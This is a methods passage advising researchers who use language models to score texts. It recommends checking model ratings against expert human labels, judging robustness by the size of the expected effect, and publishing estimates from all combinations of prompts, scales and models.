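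Scores can pass the first four checks and still be wrong. The ratings that Hong and colleagues got from GPT-4.1 were too low on average in all three runs, and a second model may share the first one's errors. Only the comparison with human scores can reveal such errors, so researchers shouldn't drop this check to save money. Pangakis and colleagues recommend having at least two experts label between 250 and 1,250 texts, and more if the category is rare. Texts used to improve the prompt don't count toward this number.

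The size of the expected finding is a better standard for these checks than a fixed cut-off such as an alpha of 0.8. If a new wording changes the difference between two parties by 3 points, that hardly matters when the difference is 40 points, but when it is 4 points, the scores aren't good enough, however high the correlations are.

The last step is to repeat the main analysis with each combination of settings. Three wordings, two scales and two models give 12 estimates of the same effect. The researcher publishes all 12, along with the prompts, the raw replies and the human scores.
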